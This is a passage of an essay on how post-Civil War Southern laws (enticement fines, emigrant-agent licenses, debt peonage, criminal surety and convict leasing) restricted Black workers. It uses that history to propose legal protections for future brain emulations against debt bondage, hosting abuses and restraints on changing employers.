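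Courts read these laws broadly. In March 1885 Dan Ellington left an Alabama farm more than four months before his contract ended and went to work for William Tarpley. Tarpley argued that he had not known about the contract, but the state supreme court ruled that ignorance was no defense. Five years later a South Carolina judge held that sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields for a share of the crop, were servants under the enticement law if the landowner directed their work.

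Although the law punished only employers, the threat of a lawsuit could put a worker's new job at risk. In 1911 John Bridges quit a job near Wake Forest, North Carolina, after a dispute over wages. His former employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court, so Bridges risked losing every job he found.

A third set of laws dealt with emigrant agents, who recruited Black workers for employers in other states. *The Law and Economics of Post-civil War Restrictions on Interstate Migration* (Bernstein 1998) describes how these agents advertised jobs, paid or advanced train fares, and sometimes paid off a worker's debt to the planter. Some agents lied. One persuaded William Pickens's family to move to Arkansas by describing it as a tropical country where bananas grew, but the family found snow when they arrived.

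States made emigrant agents' business unaffordable by charging for licenses. Georgia charged $100 a year for each county in 1876 and $500 in 1877. The higher fee was more than two and a half times the average American's yearly income, according to *Was the African American great migration delayed by outlawing emigrant agents?* (Prentice, Kónya and Prentice, 2013). State supreme courts struck down such laws in Alabama and North Carolina, but the US Supreme Court upheld Georgia's in *Williams v. Fears* (1900). Robert "Peg Leg" Williams, who lost the case, had reportedly sent 2,500 people out of two Georgia counties in six weeks. More states then adopted license fees.

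Economists disagree about how many people the fees kept in the South. North and South Carolina both set a fee of $1,000 per county in 1891, and North Carolina's court struck down the state's law two years later. Trudeau (2026), in *Licensing Emigrant Agents and African American Migration from the Carolinas, 1870-1900*, used census records to follow Black residents of the counties along the two states' shared border. He found that licensing reduced their chance of leaving the South by more than one percentage point.

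Prentice and colleagues compared Georgia, which kept its law, with Alabama, which had none from 1882 to 1903, and found no direct effect on migration. That may be because agents in Alabama still feared prosecution and worked on a small scale. Trudeau notes that a later version of their study (2018) did estimate a reduction, larger than his own, but with samples too small to rule out chance, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

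### What higher fines did to sharecroppers

Naidu studied enticement fines because laws aimed at employers are easier to evaluate than laws aimed at workers. Local officials enforced vagrancy and contract laws against Black workers when it suited them, so changing a law's wording might have had no effect in practice. The size of a worker's fine also mattered little, since a sharecropper was as unlikely to have $100 as $1,000. Enticement cases were mostly between white landowners, so the courts were more likely to follow the letter of the law, and the defendants could afford to pay.

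His model assumes that employers cannot tell in advance which workers are already under contract. They keep making offers until the expected profit only just covers the expected fines:

J × N = K × (1 − N)

Here J is the profit from hiring a worker who is free to accept, N is the share of workers who are free, and K is the fine. If J is $30 and 60 percent of workers are free, approaching a worker at random brings an expected profit of $18. If the fine is $45, the 40 percent chance of incurring it makes the expected fine $18 too, so another offer is not worth making. A higher fine makes employers approach fewer workers. This hurts even workers who would have stayed where they were, because in the model a second offer forces the current employer to raise the worker's share of the crop.

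Naidu tested this with three sets of data covering fines between 1875 and 1930:

- The work histories of 172 Black farmers in Jefferson County, Arkansas, collected for a government survey in the late 1930s. He compared sharecroppers with other farmers as the state changed its maximum fine, which it did twice.
- Daily farm wages in eleven Southern states after federal troops withdrew in the 1870s.
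- The 1940 census, which he used to see whether pay rose more slowly with age for Black men who had spent their working lives under higher fines.

The table shows what the estimates in his working paper imply.

| Outcome | Fine 10 percent higher | Fine doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year | 17% falls to about 16.5% | 17% falls to about 12% |
| Daily farm wages | Down 0.1–0.17% | Down about 0.7–1.2% |
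| Growth in Black farm workers' pay over ten years | Down about 0.6 percentage points | Down about 4.4 percentage points |

In the abstract of the published article, Naidu reports a much larger effect on moving, with a $13 rise in the fine (about 10 percent) cutting the chance of a move by 12 percent. The working paper's abstract gives the same figure, but the paper's estimates imply a cut of only about 3 percent. He may have confused the cut with the yearly chance of moving after the fine doubles, which is 12 percent. Both abstracts also put the loss in returns to experience at 0.6 percent a year, which seems to be ten times too high.

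The wage figures are for day laborers, who rarely had contracts long enough for the law to cover, so sharecroppers may have lost more. Wages fell in the year a fine went up, not earlier, which makes it less likely that legislatures raised fines because wages were already falling. License fees for emigrant agents did not rise along with the fines, so the higher fines probably did not just reflect a general increase in planters' power.

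The Arkansas evidence is thinner because it depends on two changes in one state's law. The survey also missed anyone who had left the county or given up farming by the 1930s, who may have been the people most willing to move. Naidu measured the effect of raising a fine, so his estimates do not show how much freer workers would have been with no enticement law.

### How freely Southern workers could move

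The economic historian Gavin Wright wrote that the South "was not a prison". Day laborers changed jobs often, and farm wages in the Southern states were closer to one another than to wages in the North, which Wright took as evidence of a competitive market within the region. The economic historian Robert Higgs found that planters who agreed to fix wages after the war soon resumed outbidding one another. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017) cites Stanley Lebergott's finding that planters in the older states had to offer higher wages and crop shares because so many workers were moving west.

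W. E. B. Du Bois called the South "simply an armed camp for intimidating black folk". The historian William Cohen argued that the laws on contracts, vagrancy and convict labor together created a system of involuntary servitude. Roback (1984) suggested in *Southern Labor Law in the Jim Crow Era* that labor laws gave planters more power over wages than an open market would have. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024), she questions the common belief that private prejudice alone explains the economic oppression of Black Southerners.

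Higgs's evidence fits Roback's argument quite well. Planters who could not stop one another from raising wages had good reason to want a law that would, and Bernstein thinks this is why they turned to the state. Wright's wage evidence is less helpful, because nearly all the Southern states had similar laws, which could have held wages down in all of them at once. Enticement laws also affected day laborers less than any other workers.

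But the laws did not tie most people to one plantation. A sharecropper with a 12 percent chance of moving each year has a 72 percent chance of moving at least once in ten years, compared with 84 percent if the yearly chance is 17 percent. Higher fines had a larger effect on moves to better positions, such as renting a farm for cash. Sharecroppers in Arkansas had about a 5 percent chance of making such a move each year. A 10 percent higher fine cut that chance by 5 to 6 percent, nearly twice the proportional effect on moves in general.

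### Permission to run

The closest equivalent to Mississippi's requirement of written proof of employment would be a law against running an emulation that had no approved employer. Supporters could argue that the law would help inspectors find secret copies and ensure that someone paid for the hardware.

But neither purpose requires the emulation to have a job. Inspectors need to know which host is running it, and it could pay the host out of savings or a public grant. A law that rejected an emulation that had a registered host and had paid its bill would probably be meant to make emulations work. So would a law that revoked an emulation's permit for refusing a job at the usual wage, since employers could fix that wage among themselves, as they did in Virginia.

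A law could single out emulations without mentioning them. A requirement that "every person" have registered hosting, for example, would in practice restrict only emulations, because human beings do not run on servers. Courts would need to look at whom the law affects and which cases officials choose to bring.

Legislators might also require licenses for emulated accountants or engineers to protect the public from bad work. That purpose would be hard to believe if an emulation needed a license to work for itself but not to do the same job for its former owner. Appointing guardians for penniless new copies might also be a reasonable protection, unless the law gave preference to the firm that had owned the original, as Mississippi's courts gave preference to former owners.

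### Agreements not to hire

Firms might agree not to hire each other's emulations, or write contracts that forbid emulations from working for competitors. They could say they need to keep staff until a project is finished. Planters had a similar concern, since losing workers just before the harvest could ruin a crop.

Copying makes this excuse much weaker. An emulation could finish its contract while a copy of it started work elsewhere, so the first employer would not lose a worker. If the agreement also stopped other firms from hiring the copy, it would probably be meant mainly to avoid competing for the emulation's skills, unless the employer had secrets to protect. A ban that continued after the project or the contract had ended would be another bad sign.

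Declaring such agreements void would not be enough. Most emulations would not know which clauses a court would enforce, and a cautious host might turn away anyone whose former employer threatened to sue, as happened to Bridges's employers. The law could instead let an employer sue only the emulation, and only for provable losses, while fining firms that threatened new employers. Naidu's results give some reason to think employers would respond to such fines.

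### Claims over what an emulation has learned

Courts generally let human workers take their skills to a new job, but not a former employer's secrets. An emulation's skills would be in the same file as any memories of its employer's formulas, customers and manuals, and moving to a new host would mean copying that file. The employer could claim that the transfer would disclose its trade secrets or infringe its copyrights.

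It might offer to release the file as it was before the job began. The emulation that arrived at the new host would then have no memory of the job or of anyone it had met there. For an emulation that had worked for ten years, this would be a far heavier penalty for quitting than the loss of a year's wages in Mississippi.

The firm would have a legitimate concern about its secrets, and a stronger one than it has with human employees, because a dishonest competitor could search the emulation's file for them even if the emulation refused to reveal them. The law could address this by forbidding new hosts to read an emulation's memories, requiring independent checks that they comply, and holding the emulation to the same duty of confidence as a human. A firm that rejected these protections and still demanded that the emulation stay or lose its memories would be using secrecy as a pretext.

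Several other facts would help a court to judge the claim:

- Did the firm identify the secret when it shared it, or only after the emulation asked to leave?
- Does the claim cover skills that the emulation would have learned at any similar firm?
- Does the firm let human employees who know the same secret leave with their memories intact?
- How long does the restriction last in the emulation's own time, as well as on the calendar?

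### Blocks on transfers and job offers

A host could have good reason to delay a transfer, because a thief might pretend to be the emulation and ask for its file, and checking the request would take time and money. The clearest sign of abuse would be a fee far above the cost of the check, like Georgia's charge for recruiters. A court could also look at how long the host takes to move emulations between its own data centers. If that takes an hour but a transfer to a competitor takes six months, the delay is probably not for security.

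Hosts could also keep emulations from hearing about other jobs, because they would control the network connection and could block recruiters' messages as fraud or spam. Some recruiters would be dishonest, as the Pickens family's was, but the law can punish false offers without suppressing true ones. Montgomery, Alabama, went much further than punishing false offers. It counted anyone who distributed an advertisement persuading people to leave as an emigrant agent, according to Roback, as quoted by Trudeau. An emulation should be able to receive job offers through a channel that its host cannot read or block.

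A regulator could test all these rules by tracking how often emulations change employers and whether they get better terms when they do. It would need both measures because emulations could move often and gain nothing if every host offered the same terms. If a legislature relaxed a rule in one place first, the regulator could compare that place with the rest, much as Trudeau compared the two Carolinas.

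## Keeping debt from binding the worker: sharecropping, peonage and the cost of creating an emulation

Debt gave a Southern farmworker's current employer a claim on the worker, in addition to the enticement laws that threatened anyone who might hire the worker next. Most freed people came out of the Civil War with no savings, so they had to borrow food, seed and tools every spring, usually from their landlord or a nearby store. If the harvest did not cover the loan, they started the next year owing money. Alabama's constitution forbade imprisonment for debt, but legislators there and in other Southern states found ways to punish workers who left before they had paid.

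A freed emulation could also start out in debt. Its former owner might claim that it owes a creation debt for the cost of scanning, copying or training it.

### The sharecropping year

*Credit Merchandising in the Postbellum American South* (Molinari 2002) describes how planters first tried to keep their estates going with gangs of hired workers. The workers often lived in the old slave cabins and ate the same rations as before, and some had to wait for their pay. Planters lost money when cotton prices fell and drought struck in 1866 and 1867. Freed people wanted to farm on their own, so planters divided the estates into family plots. A summary of the essay by Ransom and Sutch in *The trap of debt peonage* reports that by 1880 about four in five Black farmers in the Cotton South were tenants, more than two-thirds of them sharecroppers. About a quarter of white farmers were sharecroppers too.

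A sharecropper's crop belonged to the landlord until the two settled their accounts. A tenant who paid rent owned the crop, but the landlord had a lien on it, a legal claim to payment from the proceeds. Pizzolato (2024) explains in *Constructing debt* that both kinds of farmer lived on advances until the harvest. The landlord or a merchant supplied seed, tools, food, clothes and medicine, and recorded what they cost. After the cotton was sold, the creditor subtracted the advances and interest, and the farmer received whatever remained.

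Farmers could rarely borrow from a bank. Many Southern banks had put their capital into Confederate bonds and failed. Federal law required a new national bank to have $50,000 in capital and did not let it lend against land. By Molinari's estimate, the Cotton South in 1900 had one small bank for every 378,090 people, compared with one for every 33,372 in the country as a whole. Farmers got credit from country stores instead. Northern wholesalers let storekeepers pay for goods six months to a year later, and the storekeepers in turn let farmers buy on credit.

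Most farmers had no land to pledge, so every cotton state passed a crop lien law that let farmers mortgage a crop before it had grown. Storekeepers rode around the countryside to check on the cotton and how hard the farmers were working. Farmers who came up short after the harvest could carry the debt into the next year, but the lien then tied them to the same store.

Some merchants also used credit to control what farmers planted. Ransom and Sutch cite the journalist Henry Grady, who wrote in 1889 that merchants cut the credit of farmers who grew less cotton and more of their own food. Farmers who gave in had to buy more of their food from the store.

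Usury laws limited interest, so storekeepers collected it through their prices. Suppose a sack of flour cost $1.00 in cash and $1.30 on credit, with only the price of flour shown on the bill. If the farmer paid six months later, the extra thirty cents would equal interest of 60 percent a year, the average rate Ransom and Sutch estimated.

The creditor also usually kept the only accounts. Many Black farmers could not read them, and those who could were in no position to dispute a white landlord's figures. The sociologist Charles Johnson, who studied Macon County, Alabama, in the 1930s, found that landlords kept the books, set the charges for rations and alone knew what the cotton had sold for. One farmer told Johnson that he had been in debt for twelve years and that a man with a gun in his face gives in or dies.

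### How many farmers debt held

Ransom and Sutch argued in *One Kind of Freedom* that country stores trapped farmers in debt. The stores were 5.5 to 9 miles apart on average, too far for most customers to compare prices, so each had what they called a territorial monopoly. High prices kept farmers in debt, which tied them to the same store. Economists disputed this early on, and *Debt Peonage Re-examined* (Brown and Reynolds, 1973) was among the first replies.

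One objection is that stores were cheap to open. Their number in the Cotton South grew by 18.5 percent a year between 1870 and 1875, and kept growing, though more slowly, for another decade. If a storekeeper was making an unusually large profit by charging 60 percent, a newcomer could have charged less and taken the customers. Some critics therefore think the estimate is too high, while others think it reflects the risk that farmers would not pay.

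Molinari has another explanation for how prices could stay high while new stores opened. An established storekeeper knew which local farmers paid their debts, and a newcomer did not. In her model, storekeepers whose customers were bad risks charged even more than a monopolist normally would, and outsiders took this as a sign to stay away. A storekeeper with reliable customers would lose too much business by copying those prices, so new stores opened where customers were reliable, and prices stayed high elsewhere. Molinari does not test whether storekeepers really set prices this way.

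Expensive credit does not necessarily trap people. *Debt peonage in postbellum Georgia* (Fishback 1989) used data from the state's agriculture department and found that debts left over after the harvest were not a major problem in the 1880s. Farmers owed less when their incomes rose, which would be surprising if landlords had invented whatever debts they needed. The paper also found that relying on bought supplies in the past did not change which crops farmers grew, contrary to the claim that lenders locked them into cotton. But farmers who bought their supplies were more likely to be in debt and to keep buying supplies.

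By contrast, Angelo (1995) argues in *Wage labour deferred* that landholding, contract laws and credit together trapped a majority of sharecroppers. She also argues that planters designed the system and gained more from it than merchants did.

Johnson's figures from Macon County, which Pizzolato reports, look more like Angelo's account than Fishback's. Of 237 Black farming families, 61.7 percent ended the year owing as much as they had at the start, 26 percent owed more, and only 9.4 percent had made any progress. Johnson studied one county about fifty years after the period Fishback covered, so Johnson's and Fishback's findings could both be right.

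None of these figures measures how many people wanted to leave and could not. Naidu describes sharecroppers' debts as perpetually rolled over, yet the sharecroppers in his Arkansas sample had about a 17 percent chance of moving each year. A new landlord could pay off a farmer's debt to the old one, and the farmer would then owe the new landlord the same amount. Debt probably made it harder for many farmers to leave and easier for landlords to dictate terms. It restricted people most when the landlord could also have them arrested.

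### How leaving in debt became a crime

A landlord gained little by suing a sharecropper who owned nothing. Prosecution was a much stronger threat, and Alabama gave employers two ways to use it.

The first was a law against taking an advance with the intention of cheating the employer. Originally, prosecutors had to prove that a worker had meant to cheat when signing the contract, which they could seldom do. In 1903 the legislature added that quitting without repaying the money was sufficient evidence of that intent. Alabama courts did not let defendants testify about their unstated intentions, so a jury could convict someone who had simply quit without hearing him say that he had meant to stay. Hershaw's *Peonage* compared the people who wrote such laws to counterfeiters, who have to make false money look as real as possible.

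The second was criminal surety. When a court fined someone who could not pay, an employer could pay the fine and court costs, and the convicted person signed a contract to work off the money. Breaking that contract was another crime.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Reynolds* shows how this worked. In May 1910 an Alabama court convicted Ed Rivers of petty theft and fined him $15, plus $43.75 in costs. A farmer named J. A. Reynolds paid, and Rivers agreed to work for him for nine months and 24 days at $6 a month to repay him. If nobody had paid, the county could have made Rivers do hard labor for at most 68 days.

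Rivers worked for Reynolds for about a month and then refused to continue. Reynolds had him arrested, and a court fined him one cent for breaking the contract, plus $87.05 in costs. G. W. Broughton took over as surety, and Rivers agreed to work for him for more than fourteen months, which left him with a larger debt and a longer term than when he started with Reynolds.

### What the Supreme Court decided

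Congress had already outlawed forced labor for debt in the Peonage Act of March 1867, which it wrote with New Mexico's system of debt labor in mind. The Act voided any state law or custom that forced people to work off a debt, even if they had agreed to do so. Anyone who held a person in peonage faced one to five years in prison, a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, or both. Federal prosecutors did not use the Act in the South until 1898, when they charged William Eberhart in Georgia, according to *Law, Labor, and Land in the Postbellum Cotton South* (Karnes, 2000).

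The U.S. Supreme Court first ruled on the Peonage Act of 1867 in *Clyatt v. United States* (1905). Samuel Clyatt had gone from Georgia to Florida, had two Black men, Will Gordon and Mose Ridley, arrested for larceny, and taken them back to work off a debt. The Court upheld the Act and defined peonage as compulsory service based on debt. It held that people may agree to work off a debt as long as they can quit at any time and risk only a lawsuit for damages. But the Court reversed Clyatt's conviction, because prosecutors had charged him with returning the men to peonage and had presented no evidence that they had been in peonage before. Justice Harlan objected that the record disclosed "barbarities of the worst kind" and that the jury had been entitled to convict.

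In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Alabama's law on advances. Alonzo Bailey had taken $15 from a farming company and agreed to work for a year at $12 a month, less $1.25 a month toward the debt. He left after about five weeks. A court fined him $30 and costs, with 136 days of hard labor if he could not pay. Alabama argued that the law punished fraud and that jurors were free to acquit. The Court answered that the law also let jurors presume fraud and convict with no evidence except that a worker had quit and still owed money. It found that the law's "natural and inevitable effect" was to force people to work off debts, and struck down the presumption.

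In *Reynolds* (1914) the Court ruled against criminal surety. States may impose forced labor as a punishment for crime, an exception that convict leasing relied on, but Rivers was working to repay Reynolds under a contract between the two men. Because he risked another arrest if he stopped, the justices described him as chained to an "ever-turning wheel of servitude". Justice Holmes agreed with the result, though he thought a state could make it a crime to break a reasonable labor contract. He objected to the Alabama system because desperate people would predictably sign one contract after another, each longer than the last.

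Georgia kept a law much like Alabama's for another three decades. Its courts reasoned that *Bailey* did not apply, because Georgia let defendants make an unsworn statement to the jury. The U.S. Supreme Court found that this made no real difference and struck the law down in *Taylor v. Georgia* (1942). The worker in the case had received an advance of $19.50, about sixteen days' pay.

Florida's legislature was more persistent, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944). Florida copied Alabama's law in 1907 and dropped the presumption of fraud after *Bailey*. In 1919 the state's own supreme court struck down what was left. The legislature restored the presumption and passed the law again that year, then reenacted it in 1941 and 1943. A county judge used this law to fine Pollock, a laborer who could not read, $100 for failing to work off a $5 advance. Pollock could not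 pay, so he went to jail.

Pollock had pleaded guilty, so nobody had used the presumption against him at trial. The two dissenting justices would have upheld his conviction because a state may punish fraud and he had admitted it. The majority replied that Florida knew the presumption would fail in any contested case, and that the presumption's only remaining use was to frighten people into pleading guilty. They struck down the whole law and held that no state can make quitting work any part of a crime. Justice Jackson wrote for the majority that the main defense against bad pay and treatment is "the right to change employers".

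### Why the practice outlived the rulings

Each decision struck down only one state's law, so a worker in another state had to bring a new case, which few could do. Pollock had to post a bond of $500, a hundred times his debt, to get his case to the Supreme Court, which recognized that he would never have got there without outside help. Workers in his position usually pleaded guilty and hoped for a short sentence.

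Local judges could also ignore the details of a law. A federal commission reported in 1910 that peonage had been more complete in Maine's lumber camps than anywhere else in the country. Maine's law on advances did not presume fraud, but justices of the peace convicted workers who had taken an advance and left before working it off.

The rulings also did little about the debts themselves. A landlord could still make the loan, keep the accounts and take the crop. Pizzolato argues that landlords often did not want the money back, because a worker who had paid off the debt could leave. Some landlords used threats to enforce imaginary debts, and changing a statute would not prevent that.

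Employers who held workers without any debt could escape the Peonage Act, and federal prosecutors had turned down many cases because they could not find a debt. In *Circular No. 3591* (December 1941), Attorney General Biddle told them to rely instead on the laws against slavery and involuntary servitude. Peonage was "no small part" of the work of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Section in the 1940s, in a phrase quoted by Goluboff (2001) in *Lost Origins of Civil Rights*.

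### Hanson's case for debt

Hanson thinks debt would be good enough for most owners and would leave workers mostly free. He writes in the Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery* that debtors can largely choose their own job, home and way of life. Many people voluntarily borrow, or sell a share of their business income, and do not feel enslaved. A creditor who leaves a debtor alone may also collect more, because the debtor can take the best-paid job available. On this view, an emulation that owed money for its own creation would be much like a graduate with a student loan.

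His argument works for the kind of debtor the Court had in mind in *Clyatt*, who can quit at any time and face nothing worse than a lawsuit, but less well for one who cannot leave. The same post estimates that about 0.3 percent of the world's people are enslaved today, mostly through debt bondage. Debt can clearly coexist with a great deal of coercion, and whether it would leave an emulation free depends on the terms of the debt.

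Hanson's own wage forecast suggests that such a debt would be hard to repay. An emulation with ten cents left each year would need a century to pay off $10, even without interest. An ordinary lender would refuse such a loan, but a former owner has already spent the money on scanning and training, so it loses nothing by claiming a debt it can never fully collect. The power to decide where the emulation works could be worth more to the owner than the payments.

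### A debt that grows however much the emulation pays

Suppose an emulation owes 10,000, earns 1,000 a year and pays 900 a year for hosting. If it buys nothing else, it has 100 left for repayment. The debt shrinks only if

w − h > r × D

where w is the yearly wage, h is the cost of hosting, r is the interest rate and D is the debt. At 1 percent the interest is exactly 100, so the emulation could pay forever and still owe 10,000. At any higher rate the debt grows. At 5 percent the emulation would owe 10,400 after one year and about 23,200 after twenty, although it had never missed a payment and nobody had falsified the accounts.

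A creditor that also hosted the emulation could stop it from repaying even an interest-free loan. Raising the price of hosting from 900 to 950 a year would halve what the emulation had left for repayment, and raising it to 1,000 would leave nothing. The creditor would still receive the same 100 a year, but as payment for hosting, so none of it would reduce the debt. Southern storekeepers got around the usury laws in much the same way, by putting interest into the price of flour. A creditor that was also the employer could get the same result by cutting the wage.

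Copying could multiply the debt. If the creditor made ten copies of the emulation and each inherited the full 10,000, the creditor could claim 100,000 for scanning and training that it had paid for once. If the copies split the original debt instead, each would owe 1,000. The table compares these cases.

| Situation | Left for repayment each year | Debt per emulation | Interest rate above which the debt grows | Years to repay without interest |
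|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting costs 900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Creditor raises hosting to 950 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Creditor raises hosting to 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% | Never |
| Each of ten copies inherits the whole debt | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Ten copies divide the debt | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 10 |

The host could also affect repayment by controlling the emulation's speed. If wages and hosting costs both rose in proportion to speed, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could pay off the 10,000 in about five calendar weeks, but it would have worked for a hundred years of its own time. An emulation slowed to a hundredth of human speed would have only 1 left each year, while interest at 1 percent would add 100 in the first year. A paused emulation would earn nothing while its debt kept growing.

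A dishonest creditor could make an emulation forget its payments by restoring it from a backup made before them. The emulation would then remember the debt as it stood at the time of the backup. Unless someone independent kept a record of every payment, it would be as dependent on the creditor's books as a sharecropper who could not read.

### Comparing the safeguards

A cap on interest would do the least good by itself. Even with no interest, the emulation in the example would be paying for a century, and a creditor that was also the host could make up for the lost interest by raising the price of hosting. A cap on total payments would be better. The law could limit repayment to half of what the emulation had left after paying for hosting, for no more than ten years. The creditor in the example would then collect 500 of the 10,000 it was owed and have to write off the rest.

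Some investors would refuse to pay for scanning and training emulations on those terms. Others would back workers whom they expected to earn far more than their hosting cost, or would recover the money from employers who wanted the skill. The investor would then bear the risk that wages fell, and can judge that risk much better than someone who has just woken up as an emulation. The ten-year limit would need a matching limit in experienced time. Interest should also stop whenever the host paused or slowed the emulation against its will.

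Bankruptcy would help an emulation whose debt looked affordable until its wage fell. If a court canceled the 10,000, the emulation could save its 100 a year and afford a year without work after nine years. A human debtor usually has to ask for bankruptcy, and Pollock's experience suggests that few poor debtors would manage to. A paused emulation could not ask at all. The arithmetic is simple enough that a regulator could check every debt each year and cancel any that the emulation could not repay within a set time.

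Neither a cap nor bankruptcy would help much if the creditor could seize the emulation's file or hardware. Unlike a crop lien, which put a year's income at risk, a lien on the file would return the worker to the former owner's control. The law should therefore void any such lien.

If the lender, the host and the employer were kept separate, none of them could move charges from one bill to another. An independent host would have no reason to shut down a paying customer who had fallen behind on someone else's loan. Southern lenders show how hard this separation would be to maintain. Molinari cites the historian C. Vann Woodward, who noted that merchants tended to acquire farms and planters to open stores, until one person was often both landlord and lender. A ban on combining these roles would have to cover firms with the same owners, and stop a lender from selling the loan to the emulation's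 host or employer.

Separating the lender from the host might raise the cost of borrowing, because a host that had dealt with an emulation for years would know how reliably it paid, and an outside lender would not. An emulation could reduce this disadvantage if it controlled its payment record and could show it to any lender. Separation also would not make the debt in the example affordable, because 5 percent of 10,000 is 500 whoever makes the loan.

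The simplest protection against the tenfold claim would be a rule that no copy inherits a debt. But an emulation that owed 10,000 could then escape the debt by copying itself and deleting the original. The law could instead provide that copies ordered by a creditor, host or employer owe nothing, while copies an emulation makes of itself share its existing debt, with the total unchanged. A creditor might then press the emulation to copy itself, but this would not increase the creditor's claim.

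Banning inherited debt and barring hosts from lending to the emulations they run would do the most to prevent unpayable debts. A cap on total payments, with bankruptcy as a last resort, would deal with any that arose anyway. Former owners would have particularly weak claims against emulations they had already put to work, since years of unpaid labor might have covered the cost of scanning many times over. A law that freed emulations could cancel those debts when it took effect and allow only new loans.

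Even these protections would fail if leaving a job while in debt were a crime. The Court in *Pollock* noted that states already had general laws against fraud, and gave the example of a worker who fraudulently takes advances from several employers for the same months. Taking several advances would not be good evidence of fraud by an emulation, because five copies could honestly do five jobs at once. A prosecutor should have to prove that the emulation never intended to supply the copies. The law should also forbid any firm to pay an emulation's fine in return for its labor. Otherwise, one small offense could lead to a series of ever longer contracts, like those Rivers signed.

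## Closing the exception for punishment of crime: convict leasing

After 1914 an Alabama employer could no longer pay a convicted worker's fine in return for labor, but the county could still lease the worker to a coal mine. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude "except as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been ...". The exception does not limit which crimes count, who may use the labor or how long it may last.

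### How a short sentence became a year in a mine

In 1908 a court in Shelby County, Alabama, sentenced Green Cottenham to thirty days of hard labor for vagrancy. He had no lawyer. According to Carmack's *Convict Labor System*, the court added fees for the sheriff, the clerk and the witnesses. Cottenham could not pay them, so he had to serve almost a year. He went straight to a mine owned by the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company (TCI), which paid the county $12 a month for him.

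More than forty men from Shelby County went to the same group of mines that winter. Nearly half had jumped a freight train, according to the jail log quoted in Slavery by Another Name. Others were there for gambling, adultery or "assault with a stick".

In Alabama, the state leased out people convicted of felonies, and the counties leased out people convicted of lesser offenses, who usually had to work off their court costs after serving their sentences. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System* adds that coal officials often faked reports of bad conduct to keep experienced miners longer.

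Felony sentences could be long even without added costs. In 1875 Georgia made stealing a hog a felony unless the jury recommended mercy. Monday Haines, a Black man, received twelve years for stealing four hogs and was still making bricks for a private company nine years later (Muller 2018, *Freedom and Convict Leasing in the Postbellum South*). In Chatham County, which includes Savannah, courts sent 76 percent of the Black people indicted between 1866 and 1879 into the lease system, compared with 45 percent of whites. About half of the whites received only a fine, but just 14 percent of Black defendants did.

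### What lessees paid and governments earned

A lessee housed, fed and guarded the convicts and could work them for the length of the contract. Georgia's first lease, in 1868, gave a railroad builder a hundred prisoners for a year for $2,500, or about seven cents a day each. The next contractor got the whole prison population and paid only for their keep. Under a twenty-year lease signed in 1876, Georgia's lessees together paid $25,000 a year, or about $21 for each convict in 1880.

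Alabama charged much more. It graded prisoners by strength and skill, and from 1888 TCI paid between $9 and $18.50 a month per prisoner. Even so, *Convicts and Comrades* (Sezer, 2024) cites federal reports that put the cost of prison labor at 19 percent of the cost of free labor.

Georgia's prison system had lost money in most years before the Civil War. Under the twenty-year lease, the system brought in $25,000 a year and rarely cost more than $10,000. In Alabama, convicts provided between 2 and 7 percent of state revenue until 1895. Their share peaked at 25 percent in 1918, when they brought in $2.1 million, according to the Alabama Department of Archives & History's *Alabama Convict Labor Revenue and Demographics, 1896* (2021). By then the state was running mines itself and spent some of that money on expenses. Its net profit from convicts over the four years to 1918 was about 9 percent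 of state revenue. These figures exclude what the counties earned.

### How many convicts died

The Georgia figures below come from two officials. Governor Colquitt passed on the prison keeper's count in *Biennial message of Governor Alfred H. Colquitt to the General Assembly* (1880), and O'Daniel, the state's chief prison physician, reported in *Vital Statistics, Etc., and the Hygiene of the Convicts* (1895). The Alabama figures are from the Encyclopedia of Alabama.

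| Prisoners | Number | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 1878–1880 | 1,239 falling to 1,187 | 80 in two years | About 33 |
| Georgia, 1890–1894 | About 1,660 on average, implied by the death rate | 232 in four years | 35 |
| Alabama state prisoners in mines, to 1896 | 1,710 | 233 in two years | About 68 |
| Alabama county prisoners in mines, to 1896 | 745 | 181 in two years | About 121 |

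The Alabama rates are rough because they were calculated by dividing two years of deaths by the number of prisoners at the end of that period. The encyclopedia also gives a lower range of 40 to 50 per thousand for state prisoners. For comparison, the physician P. D. Sims told a national prison congress in 1886 that about 15 prisoners per thousand died each year in state prisons that did not lease convicts, and 64 per thousand in those that did.

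Most of the convicts were Black. In Georgia in 1880, over 90 percent were. In Alabama in 1896, Black people made up 87.5 percent of state convicts but 45 percent of the population. North Carolina State Penitentiary's *Report of Architect & Warden* lists 942 new prisoners in the two years to October 1880, 819 of them Black. At the start of that period, two-thirds of the state's 1,102 convicts were working on railroads.

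Colquitt took a fall in deaths and escapes as proof of "humane treatment". O'Daniel, a state official, thought a death rate of 35 per thousand was low, because many convicts arrived sick from the jails. But he counted 36 people killed in four years, including ten in premature explosions and eight trying to escape. Thirty years after abolition, he also told his fellow doctors that Georgia's convicts were "owned and controlled by lessees".

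### Why a lessee had little reason to keep a convict alive

An employer who thinks only of money will pay for better food or safer tunnels if

c < (d₀ − d₁) × R

where c is the yearly cost of the improvement for each worker, d₀ and d₁ are the chances of death without it and with it, and R is what the employer loses when a worker dies. Suppose that $15 a year would cut the yearly risk of death from 7 percent to 3 percent. A slaveholder who would have to pay $1,000 for another worker saves $40 on average, so the improvement is worth buying. A lessee who can get another convict from the state, and loses only $100 while the newcomer learns the job, saves $4 and will not buy it.

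Brinkley (1999), reviewing Matthew Mancini's history *One Dies, Get Another*, argues that when a worker costs nothing to replace, money spent on food, shelter and medicine only reduces profit. Lessees also had no claim to a convict's children and could not keep a convict after the sentence ended. Coal companies schemed to keep skilled miners, which suggests that some convicts were worth more to them than others, but the same companies often sent sick and dying men home.

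Inspection did not make up for the missing incentive. *Medical Service for Convicts* (1886) complained that lessees hired and paid the doctors in Georgia's camps. That year a Joint Penitentiary Committee of the state legislature found considerable danger from falling slate at a mine run by Joseph E. Brown, a US senator and former governor, and advised his company to "be more careful".

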